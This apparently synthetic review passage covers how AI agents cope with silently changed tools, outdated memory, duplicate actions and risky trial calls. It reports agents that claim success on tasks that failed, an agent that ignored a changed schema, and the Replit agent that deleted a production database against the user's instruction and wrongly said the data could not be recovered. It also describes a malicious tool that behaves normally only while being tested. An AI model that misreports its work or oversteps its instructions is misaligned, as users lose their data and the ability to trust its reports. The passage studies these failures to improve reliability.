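| Saved scripts | A program that creates an event | Change the code and test it again |
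| Weights | A tendency to write `attendees` | Train the model again |

Retrieved records are harder to correct than a single file, because several entries can contain the same outdated fact. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an agent that operates apps through their screens and ranks its saved workflows by how often and how recently it has used them, so outdated ones gradually fall in the ranking. A workflow used often before a change might still rank high for a while afterward.

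An outdated memory can be just as relevant to a request as a current one, so ranking memories by relevance doesn't filter out the outdated ones. *PACMI* (2026) therefore describes a system that records which memories depend on which others. If the calendar's field name changes, such a system could also flag a saved script that uses the old name. The system keeps the outdated memory as history instead of deleting it.

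*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, notes that stored procedures have an advantage over changes to a model's weights because people can inspect them. But a procedure usually omits the evidence behind it, so the survey recommends testing procedures, keeping old versions and retiring those that stop working. Retraining the weights may also make the model forget other tools, as the experiments with simulated trial and error showed.

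All these corrections require somebody to notice that the knowledge is wrong.

### When experience is worse than none

The rename from `attendees` to `guests` is one of seven silent changes in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Two others, which replace `end_time` and rename the priorities, also affect the form of a call. The remaining four change what a number means by altering the direction of the priority scale, the numbering of weekdays, the numbering of months or the unit of a duration.

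The changes affect a calendar and a task list. Another change, in a mail client, altered who receives a reply by default. The agents always specified the recipients, so this change did no harm, and the researchers left it out of their averages.

The experiment compares agents that differ only in their experience:

1. An agent with valid experience first completes a similar task on the current version of the service.
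2. An agent with out-of-date experience completes that task on the other version.
3. An agent without experience starts directly with the final task.

The earlier task counts only if it succeeds, and it stays in the conversation. A program then checks whether the stored result of the final task matches the request. Each change runs in both directions, so each version is sometimes the new one.

Xu and colleagues also varied how much the documentation explains, though it always describes the running version. Complete documentation explains what each value means. Incomplete documentation gives only the range, such as "an integer from 1 to 4", and the user explains what the values mean in the earlier task but not in the final one. The table gives averages for six models, in percent.

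| Documentation and change | Success without experience | Success with valid experience | Success with out-of-date experience | Looked up the documentation first, without → with out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, new meaning of a number | 63 | 100 | 23 | 35 → 1 |
| Complete, new form listed in the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 | 25 → 6 |
| Complete, new form only in the documentation | 100 | 100 | 26 | 100 → 1 |
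| Complete, new meaning of a number | 88 | 100 | 42 | 70 → 0 |

The 63% reflects the models' default guesses. Agents without experience always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Agents with out-of-date experience always started with the old meaning in these tests, but 23% succeeded by later noticing and correcting the mistake.

Experienced agents mostly copied their earlier call without checking it. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the schema no longer listed `duration_minutes` but used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." Agents referred to their earlier task about as often when their experience was valid as when it was out of date, so their reasoning was not a useful sign of outdated experience.

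Whether an agent recovered depended almost entirely on whether it read back the stored result. In the tests with a typed tool definition and complete documentation, 94 of the 97 runs that started with the old form and then read the result succeeded. Of the 184 runs that started with the old form and didn't read the result, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash usually copied the old form, but it read back every write and succeeded in all of these tests. MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5%.

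Users would rarely have learned of the failures. When the agent had out-of-date experience and failed, it still reported completing the task in 347 of 348 runs with complete documentation and in 92% of runs with incomplete documentation.

More experience made the problem worse. In the tests with complete documentation and typed tools, success after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. Lookups fell from 4% to zero.

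### Notes and scripts after a change

An agent that forgot everything would avoid these mistakes but lose information it needs. To test this, Xu and colleagues had the user define something in the earlier task, such as which two people make up "my review panel", and refer to it in the final task. They stored the experience in four ways.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Success with valid experience (%) | Success with out-of-date experience (%) | Started with the old form after a change (%) |
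|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100 | 47 | 83 |
| Memory file shown in a new conversation | 99 | 72 | 37 |
| Three retrieved entries from that file | 96 | 76 | 27 |
| Saved script with a note | 91 | 61 | 71 |

Agents without experience succeeded in only 3–10% of these tasks, so out-of-date experience was much better than none, even though it was worse than none in the first experiment. The agents nearly always included the right people or other content in their first write and made their mistakes in how they called the tool. It would make sense to store the user's information separately from the tool's field names, so that a developer can replace the field names without losing the user's information.

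Notes did less harm than the full conversation, partly because only 60% to 73% of the memory files recorded the old form. Agents with notes also consulted the documentation more often than agents with the full conversation. Xu and colleagues didn't test why, and they didn't test knowledge stored in a model's weights.

### What the remedies achieved

Xu and colleagues then tried to get agents with out-of-date experience to check the tool. They added text to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) in some cases and alongside the user's request in others. The table gives the success rate and average number of model calls.

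| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46%, 4.0 calls | 23%, 4.8 calls |
| Version number and update notice | 50%, 3.9 calls | Not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29%, 4.0 calls | Not tested |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99%, 3.7 calls | 25%, 5.1 calls |
| The documentation itself in the system prompt | 54%, 3.5 calls | Not tested |
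| The documentation itself beside the request | 99%, 2.9 calls | Not tested |
| Every write returns the stored object | 79%, 4.6 calls | Not tested |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91%, 6.5 calls | 69%, 10.6 calls |

The update notice gave a date and referred the agent to the documentation, but didn't specify what had changed. Neither the notice nor recording the service's version in a memory file helped much.

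With the instruction in the system prompt, agents used the old form first in 96% of runs, up from 80%. They followed the instruction in 98% of the earlier tasks, and reading the old documentation gave them more evidence for the old form. They followed it in only 4% of the final tasks, apparently because they had no reason to read the documentation again.

Placing the same instruction beside the request made every agent search the documentation. Searching was enough when the documentation contained the answer, but almost useless when it didn't. Read-back worked in both cases because it shows what the service did.

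Even when every write returned the stored object, so that the agent didn't need to request it, 77 failures remained. In 59 of them, the agent received an object that showed the mistake but didn't write again. Engländer and colleagues saw agents overlook planted solutions in a similar way.

Agents also copied the habit of checking. Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with one they had written themselves, which ended with a read-back, a call to check what had been written. After a change, 84% of agents read back their own write and 88% succeeded, compared with 30% and 46% of agents that kept their own earlier task. When the written task left out the read-back, 58% succeeded. The researchers warn that written histories can hide the problem in experiments. For developers, the result suggests saving a read-back with each example of a successful call.

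The experiment has important limits. The services were small and artificial, each pair of versions differed in one detail, and the tasks were short. All six models ran in the same simple agent program, and they might do better in one with its own checking step. Xu and colleagues tested most remedies only when the experience was in the conversation. They didn't preregister the tests that used incomplete documentation, and in those tests the user stated the old rule outright, so the results may not apply to rules that an agent discovers through trial calls. The experiment also left out the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

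### Memory that survived an update

Memory can remain useful after an interface changes. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on an Android phone and writes a manual for each app it uses. In one test, the agent had to open a page four menus deep in an unfamiliar app. It took a median of 18.5 steps without memory, but only 6 or 7 once the manual contained the route.

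Ying and colleagues then updated the app, replacing two of the tabs at the bottom of the screen with a hub page. The agent needed 6 steps with the manual from the old version and 13 to 15 without it. This was a small test on an app the researchers had built, and in a familiar messaging app the manual saved no steps.

The result most likely differs because the agent sees the current screen at every step. It can see that a tab is missing before trying to tap it, whereas the reply "accepted" looks the same whether or not the calendar stored any guests. Coati also compares the screen before and after each action, a built-in read-back, and gives current observations precedence over the manual.

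How an agent uses its memory may also matter. *DeltaReplay* (2026) distinguishes agents that read memory as advice from agents that execute stored sequences of actions. Coati's manual is advice. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents with a saved script started with the old form of the call about twice as often as agents with only a memory file. But the agents with only a memory file were also free to ignore it, and many still made the old call.

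Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, found no harm from outdated advice when the request contained all the current facts. One stored procedure was to add up the cheapest item in each category, which gives the wrong answer when a discount makes a more expensive pair cheaper. The model found the cheaper combination every time. This fits the success of putting documentation beside the request. However, Cao tested only one small model on 32 short cases, once each.

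Other results with changing tools are mixed. In Toh and colleagues' test, notes cut Qwen 3.6 27B's calls to outdated names by 44% but did not reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Xu and colleagues report that agents with records from earlier versions of ProEvolve's shop made somewhat fewer calls but succeeded no more often, and sometimes less often.

### Why a visible sign may not be enough

Visible failures may not be enough to make agents adapt when their tools change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests this with groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group works at a time, and the working group changes without notice during a 90-turn conversation. Calls to the other groups return a plain failure message, so an agent that keeps using its old tools can see that they no longer work.

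Ye's main score multiplies the shares of calls that go to the working group after each change:

```
score = share after change 1 × share after change 2 × ...
```

An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes therefore scores 0.25. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.14, but it completed 69–100% of the turns, depending on the sequence of changes, because it often called several groups at once and one of them usually worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more often left out the working group. When the working group switched to one that had never worked before, Gemini completed as few as 23% of the turns.

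Telling the models to reuse the last tool that worked and switch groups after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It hardly affected the two weaker models. A visible error therefore gives an agent the evidence it needs, but some agents also need a rule for using that evidence, and even a rule hardly helps others.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, found a similar gap between having new information and acting on it. Their benchmark concerns facts about users. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, without saying that they can no longer cycle. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises that the old fact no longer holds, rejects a question that assumes it does, and accounts for the change when planning the user's commute.

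The best model in Chao and colleagues' study answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. Models often found the newer statement but didn't apply it. The study didn't cover tools, but an agent makes the same kind of mistake when it reads a tool definition listing `guests` and then writes `attendees`.

What an agent stores in memory may also affect how much it checks. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares lessons drawn from successes with lessons drawn from failures. GPT-5.5 did 720 tasks under each condition, and a model revised the list of lessons after every 20 tasks. The tools didn't change.

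| Memory | Needed tools found (%) | Turns per task | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 6.1 | 68.1 |
| Lessons from failures | 81.0 | 6.3 | 71.0 |
| Lessons from successes | 78.7 | 5.4 | 72.2 |
| Both | 81.1 | 5.5 | 73.2 |

Lessons from successes shortened the agent's work, while lessons from failures made it search more widely. Skipping a search saves time until the tool changes, and then it causes trouble. Xu and colleagues discarded failed attempts at the earlier task, so their agents could learn only from successes. A record of a past failure, such as an event stored without guests, might make agents check more often, but neither experiment tested this.

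### When read-back is worth the calls

Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough rule for when an experienced agent should read back its writes. Let *p* be the probability that the tool has changed since the agent gained its experience. With complete documentation, an agent succeeds in 100% of tasks if nothing has changed. If something has, it succeeds in 46% without the instruction to read back and 91% with it. Expected success is then

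```
without read-back:  (1 − p) × 1.00 + p × 0.46  =  1 − 0.54p
with read-back:     (1 − p) × 1.00 + p × 0.91  =  1 − 0.09p
gain:                                             0.45p
```

At a 10% chance of change, read-back turns about 4.5 failures per 100 tasks into successes.

The agent pays for the check every time. After a change, the instruction added 2.5 model calls per task. The researchers didn't measure its cost when nothing had changed, so suppose it is one call to read the result. The average cost is then 1 × (1 − *p*) + 2.5*p*, or 1 + 1.5*p* calls. If a failed task costs as much as *L* model calls, read-back is worthwhile when

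```
0.45 × p × L  >  1 + 1.5p
```

| Cost of a failed task, in model calls | Read back if the chance of a change is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

Suppose the part of the calendar that an agent uses changes about twice a year. A week-old note has about a 4% chance of being out of date, which justifies a read-back if a failure is as bad as 100 extra calls. A day-old note has about a 0.5% chance, which is too low to justify one.

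The rule assumes that read-back never spoils a correct result, which Xu and colleagues didn't test. It also assumes that the tool shows the stored state in plain terms, as theirs did, rather than just as the numbers the agent sent. The rule probably undervalues read-back when the agent corrects its notes afterwards, because an outdated note can spoil every later task until someone fixes it.

Reading the documentation may be the better choice if it is reliable. With complete documentation, the instruction beside the request raised success after a change by 54 points and added only about 0.6 calls when nothing had changed. With incomplete documentation, it raised success by two points, compared with 46 for read-back. On these figures, reading the documentation gives higher expected success than read-back only if the documentation explains at least about 83% of the changes.

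The averages also hide large differences between models. With complete documentation, the instruction to read back writes raised MiniMax-M3's post-change success rate from 5% to 81%, a gain of 0.76*p*. Qwen3.8-Flash gained nothing, because it already read back every write.

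## Trial calls that have side effects

On a real service, a trial call may email a stranger, charge a card or delete a file. Whether an agent can risk such a call depends on three properties that people easily confuse: safety, idempotence and reversibility.

### Safe, idempotent and reversible calls

The terms "safe" and "idempotent" come from HTTP, whose current standard is RFC 9110. A safe call is a request to read without changing anything on the server, though the server may still log the request, according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*. A call is idempotent if making it several times has the same intended effect as making it once. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, a client can repeat such a request when it doesn't know whether the first one arrived.

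A call is reversible if a later call can restore the previous state. HTTP has no category for this.

| Call | Safe | Idempotent | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an event | Yes | Yes | Nothing to undo |
| Set an event's title to "Security Review" | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent kept the old title |
| Create a private event | No | No | Yes, by deleting it |
| Delete a file that has no backup | No | Yes | No |
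| Email an invitation to Grace | No | No | No |

Deleting a file is idempotent because deleting it twice leaves the server in the same state as deleting it once, even if the second call returns an error. But the file is gone after the first call. Creating a private event is not idempotent, since a repeated call makes a second event, but the agent can delete both.

Repeating a call can do harm even if the call is idempotent. If a model deletes a file by name and someone uploads a new file under the same name before the model repeats the call, the second call deletes the new file.

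### How a retry can charge a card twice

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $40.

1. The client sends the charge to the payment service.
2. The service charges the card.
3. The connection breaks before the response arrives, and the client reports a timeout.
4. The agent takes the timeout for a failure and sends the charge again.
5. The service receives a valid new request and charges the card a second time.

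A timeout looks the same whether the service never received the request, has completed it or is still working on it. To make retries safe, the client can send an idempotency key, a string that stays the same for the original request and every retry. The service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action, such as charging a card.

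*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* derives the key from the action itself:

```
key = hash(agent, type of action, content, time window)
```

If an idempotency key is derived from the request's contents and a time window, the agent doesn't have to remember it, but a retry just after the window ends gets a new key and loses the protection against duplicates. Two identical purchases that the user intends can also share a key if they fall in the same window. A random key, created once per intended action and then saved, avoids both problems.

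Under Stripe's rules, repeating an idempotency key with different arguments causes an error, so a model exploring a tool should use a new key for each new trial call and reuse a key only when retrying the same call.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents repeat an action by mistake. The experiment used 12 types of task and six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. A program made selected calls fail in predetermined ways and recorded everything the services actually did. The table shows how often six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused a duplicate action.

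| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the response got lost | Timeout | 0.5 |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | Status code 500 | 8 |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56 |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74 |

The models did well in the first case because they usually read back the state before retrying. Two weaker models caused duplicates in 18% of those runs. In the third case, the agent read back the state and found nothing because the original request had not yet arrived, so the agent sent another.

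Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time *T* when the service never receives its first request. It must then resend the request before *T*. But a late request looks the same to the agent as a lost one until its effect becomes visible. If that happens after *T*, the agent has already resent the request, and the service carries out both.

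Waiting longer helps only when the delay is short. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited up to an hour before checking prevented duplicates and completed the task in 84% of runs, taking about 50 simulated minutes per run. A program that automatically attached idempotency keys did so in 94% of runs, taking 1.5 simulated minutes per run.

Offering an idempotency key on every write that wasn't already idempotent reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across four models. Agents used the keys in 98% of runs without being told to. Most of the remaining duplicates after a late request came from agents that had sent their first attempt without a key.

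An unreliable way to check whether a write succeeded can even do harm. Agents duplicated 13% of writes they could not read back, compared with 28–31% of other writes without a key. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened. Automatic retries in the client did more harm, cutting the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%, because the client repeated the call before the model saw any error.

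The percentages apply only to calls in which Li introduced a fault, so they don't show how often duplicates happen in practice. The 74% figure mostly reflects the choice of services, since a model gets no error to react to when the network delivers a request twice. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, and this finding is probably more general.

### Exploring only with calls that read

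A simple way to avoid these side effects is to explore only with read-only calls. This assumes that the agent knows which calls are read-only, that these calls cost nothing and reveal nothing, and that the agent can learn from them how to make calls that write.

The caller often doesn't know whether a trial call will have side effects. A tool's name can mislead, and its description may not include the HTTP method, which isn't conclusive anyway. Many services use POST for long searches, although POST can also create or change data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), an IETF draft standard, proposes a separate method for such searches that would be explicitly safe. A GET request can also delete something if a developer writes it that way.

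If a service offers read-only credentials and enforces them correctly, the agent doesn't need to know in advance which calls write data, because any write will fail whatever the call is named. But many tools come with a single key that permits everything.

A trial search can use up a paid quota or trigger a rate limit that blocks the user's real work. It also reveals the search terms to the tool's operator. An agent that tests a search tool with "Grace's dismissal" may disclose the dismissal before Grace knows about it. The documents or web pages that the search returns may also contain text written to manipulate the agent. A developer can limit usage in advance with a budget, and limit disclosure with invented search terms. Invented terms reveal less, but the agent may also learn less from them, because a search for a person who doesn't exist returns an empty list even when the tool works.

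The third assumption is the weakest. Reading existing events shows the agent that the calendar stores participants under `guests`, but not that the server ignores `attendees` or that creating an event sends an email. Simulated trial and error doesn't show whether the assumption holds, because the tools it used mostly looked up information.

An agent can still learn a lot from reads before its first write. Stored events show field names, date formats and typical values, and a log of other people's calls may show what their writes did. Starting with reads reduces the number of trial writes, but the agent usually needs at least one. The proposal therefore works better as a rule to read first than as a ban on trial writes. The first write should be easy to undo, such as creating a private event on a spare calendar.

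### Test accounts, dry runs and simulators

A test account lets an agent write without touching real data, but it can mislead the agent if it behaves differently from the real service. For example, a test payment account may accept cards that a bank would refuse. The account must also be isolated from real people and systems. An event on a test calendar still sends a real invitation if the agent enters a real person's address. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during security tests that were supposed to be contained.

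In a dry run, the service checks a call and reports what it would do without doing it. This catches bad arguments and missing permissions, but not faults that occur only when the service carries out the action. If the agent adds `dry_run: true` and the server ignores unrecognized fields, the server carries out the call for real. An agent should therefore confirm from the documentation that the option exists before relying on it.

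A simulator replaces the service, so no trial call can do harm. However, the agent learns how the simulator behaves, not the service itself. The simulator is based on what its author knew or assumed about the service, so it is likely to lack undocumented changes.

### Holding back what can't be undone

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, extend this idea to agents' tool calls. A developer writes an adapter for each tool that assigns its effects to one of three main classes:

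- **Reversible:** Atomix makes the call at once and runs an opposite call if the task fails. For example, it cancels a hotel reservation.
- **Bufferable:** Atomix holds back a local change, such as writing a file, and applies it at the end.
- **Irreversible:** Atomix holds back the call itself, such as an email, until the task's other steps have succeeded.

One test of this used 500 emails that should not have been sent because the task around them failed or was abandoned. Atomix sent none of them, and it sent all 500 emails in a matching set of successful tasks. A method that relied only on undoing actions afterwards sent 400 of the unwanted emails. When the email tool was deliberately given the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of them.

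The protection therefore depends on someone knowing what the tool does, which is often what an exploring agent is trying to find out. Atomix also covers only calls that pass through its adapters. When it holds back an email, the agent receives a notice that the email is queued. The mail service hasn't received the call yet, so the agent learns nothing from the trial about how the service would handle it.

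### Labels for what a tool does

MCP lets a server label each tool with hints, such as whether it is read-only, destructive or idempotent. A client could use these hints to decide which calls need the user's approval. But they come from the same server as the tool, and they are only advisory under the protocol. A careless or dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

Someone with access to the service's internal state can check such labels by experiment. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, did this for the 128 functions in the multi-turn part of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. They ran each function in the benchmark's simulators and compared the state before and after. A function that never changed anything counted as a read, and a write counted as idempotent if repeating it changed nothing further. They found 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16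 of the writes weren't idempotent. The command `rm`, which deletes a file, was idempotent because the second attempt fails and changes nothing, while copying a file wasn't.

Whether a write is destructive is a matter of judgement. Two people and two language models labelled the functions independently, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Both models counted overwriting a file as destructive, for example, but neither person did. The final list includes every function that any of the four marked as destructive, 24 in total.

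The researchers then added these labels to the tool descriptions in MCP's format. This made no measurable difference to the eight models' success. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The models weren't told to use the labels, so the result shows only that supplying them isn't enough.

Models can also infer labels from documentation and records of use. In *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), models wrote a "contract" for each of 100 invented tools, stating what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A program used the contracts to show an agent only the tools that made sense at each step. Agents completed 98.0% of 102 tasks with the best set of inferred contracts, 99.0% with handwritten contracts and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools.

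The risk labels were much less accurate than these figures suggest. Without records of use, models assigned the right level of risk to only 63–67% of tools on average. These errors didn't lower test scores because a program simulated the results of all calls, so no call had real side effects. A contract that is good enough for choosing the next tool may therefore be too inaccurate for deciding which tools an agent is allowed to try.

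### Asking the user first

Many agents have instructions to ask before they do something irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, tested whether small models can learn to do this. They built a simulated office with tools for email, contacts, tasks and a calendar. They counted sending an email as destructive because it can't be taken back. The instructions told the model to get confirmation before any irreversible action, but Qwen3-4B made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 tasks.

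The researchers fine-tuned the model on correct examples from the office, then tested it in an online shop with tools it had never seen. The table shows how many calls in the 547 shop tasks made a payment, cancellation or refund without confirmation.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success in the office (%) | Success in the shop (%) | Unconfirmed calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6 | 74.4 | 7 |
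| Office examples and public data | 99.4 | 79.0 | 37 |
| The same, without examples of needless refusals | 99.2 | 82.6 | 24 |
| The same, with effect labels and some tools renamed | 99.2 | 83.9 | 19 |
| The same, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 99.0 | 73.9 | 64 |

The last three rows all use the filtered data. Training nearly eliminated unconfirmed calls in the office but made them more common in the shop. The models had apparently learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names, not with the consequences of a call. With effect labels added, the figure fell from 24 to 19, but that drop could be chance. This is a problem for exploration because an agent most needs to ask for confirmation when a tool is unfamiliar. However, the result covers only small models.

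In the BFCL experiment, Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who answered the agent's questions. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, none of the nine models completed more than six with every such call confirmed. The models included Claude Haiku 5.5 and, on part of the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They were less reckless than this count suggests, because the user had already requested those actions and the models had no instruction to ask again.

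Asking the user to confirm a call also can't reveal a silent change, because the user approves what the agent believes the call will do, which may differ from what it actually does. If the calendar has switched from minutes to seconds, the agent asks whether to book "Security Review" for 60 minutes, the user agrees, the agent sends 60, and the service books one minute.

### A deleted production database

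In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He reported that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held its live data, after he told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin recovered the data, even though the agent had told him this was impossible.

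The deletion doesn't appear to have been a trial call to find out how the database worked. The agent wrote afterwards that it had acted after database queries came back empty. If this account is right, the agent mistook an ambiguous result for a fault and tried to repair it. However, a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

The incident is still relevant to trial calls because they could have damaged the data through the same weakness. The agent could change live data from a development session, and the only safeguard was an instruction. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which would also limit the damage from a badly chosen trial call.

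### Tools that behave well only during trials

A tool's owner may also be hostile. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool that gives normal results while an agent tests it and does harm only when a later call meets a hidden condition. The paper's benchmark has 1,970 such cases, along with matching harmless ones. In each case, the agent makes three trial calls, and a defence system must then accept or reject the final call. One search tool, for example, becomes harmful when the call exports data with cross-checking switched off.

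Trial calls do more harm than good if they lead the agent to trust a tool whose harmful side effects they didn't trigger. More calls wouldn't guarantee safety either, because a side effect may occur only with a specific combination of inputs, and no practical number of calls can rule that out.

The researchers trained models to judge the final call from its arguments and the results of the trials. Their score starts at 100 and falls with both kinds of mistake:

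```
score = 100 − 2 × harmful calls accepted (%) − 1.5 × harmless calls rejected (%)
```

The score can't go below zero. The best version accepted 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones, for an average score of 84.2. On tasks unlike its training data, it scored 56.9, which is equivalent to accepting about 12% of harmful calls and rejecting about 12% of harmless ones if the two error rates are equal.

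Even these results may be optimistic, because the harmful call in the search example contains suspicious settings and the defence system receives a count of them. A hostile tool could instead be built to cause harm during a call that looks entirely ordinary. Restricting what the tool can reach would limit the harm in that case too, since it doesn't depend on recognising the dangerous call.
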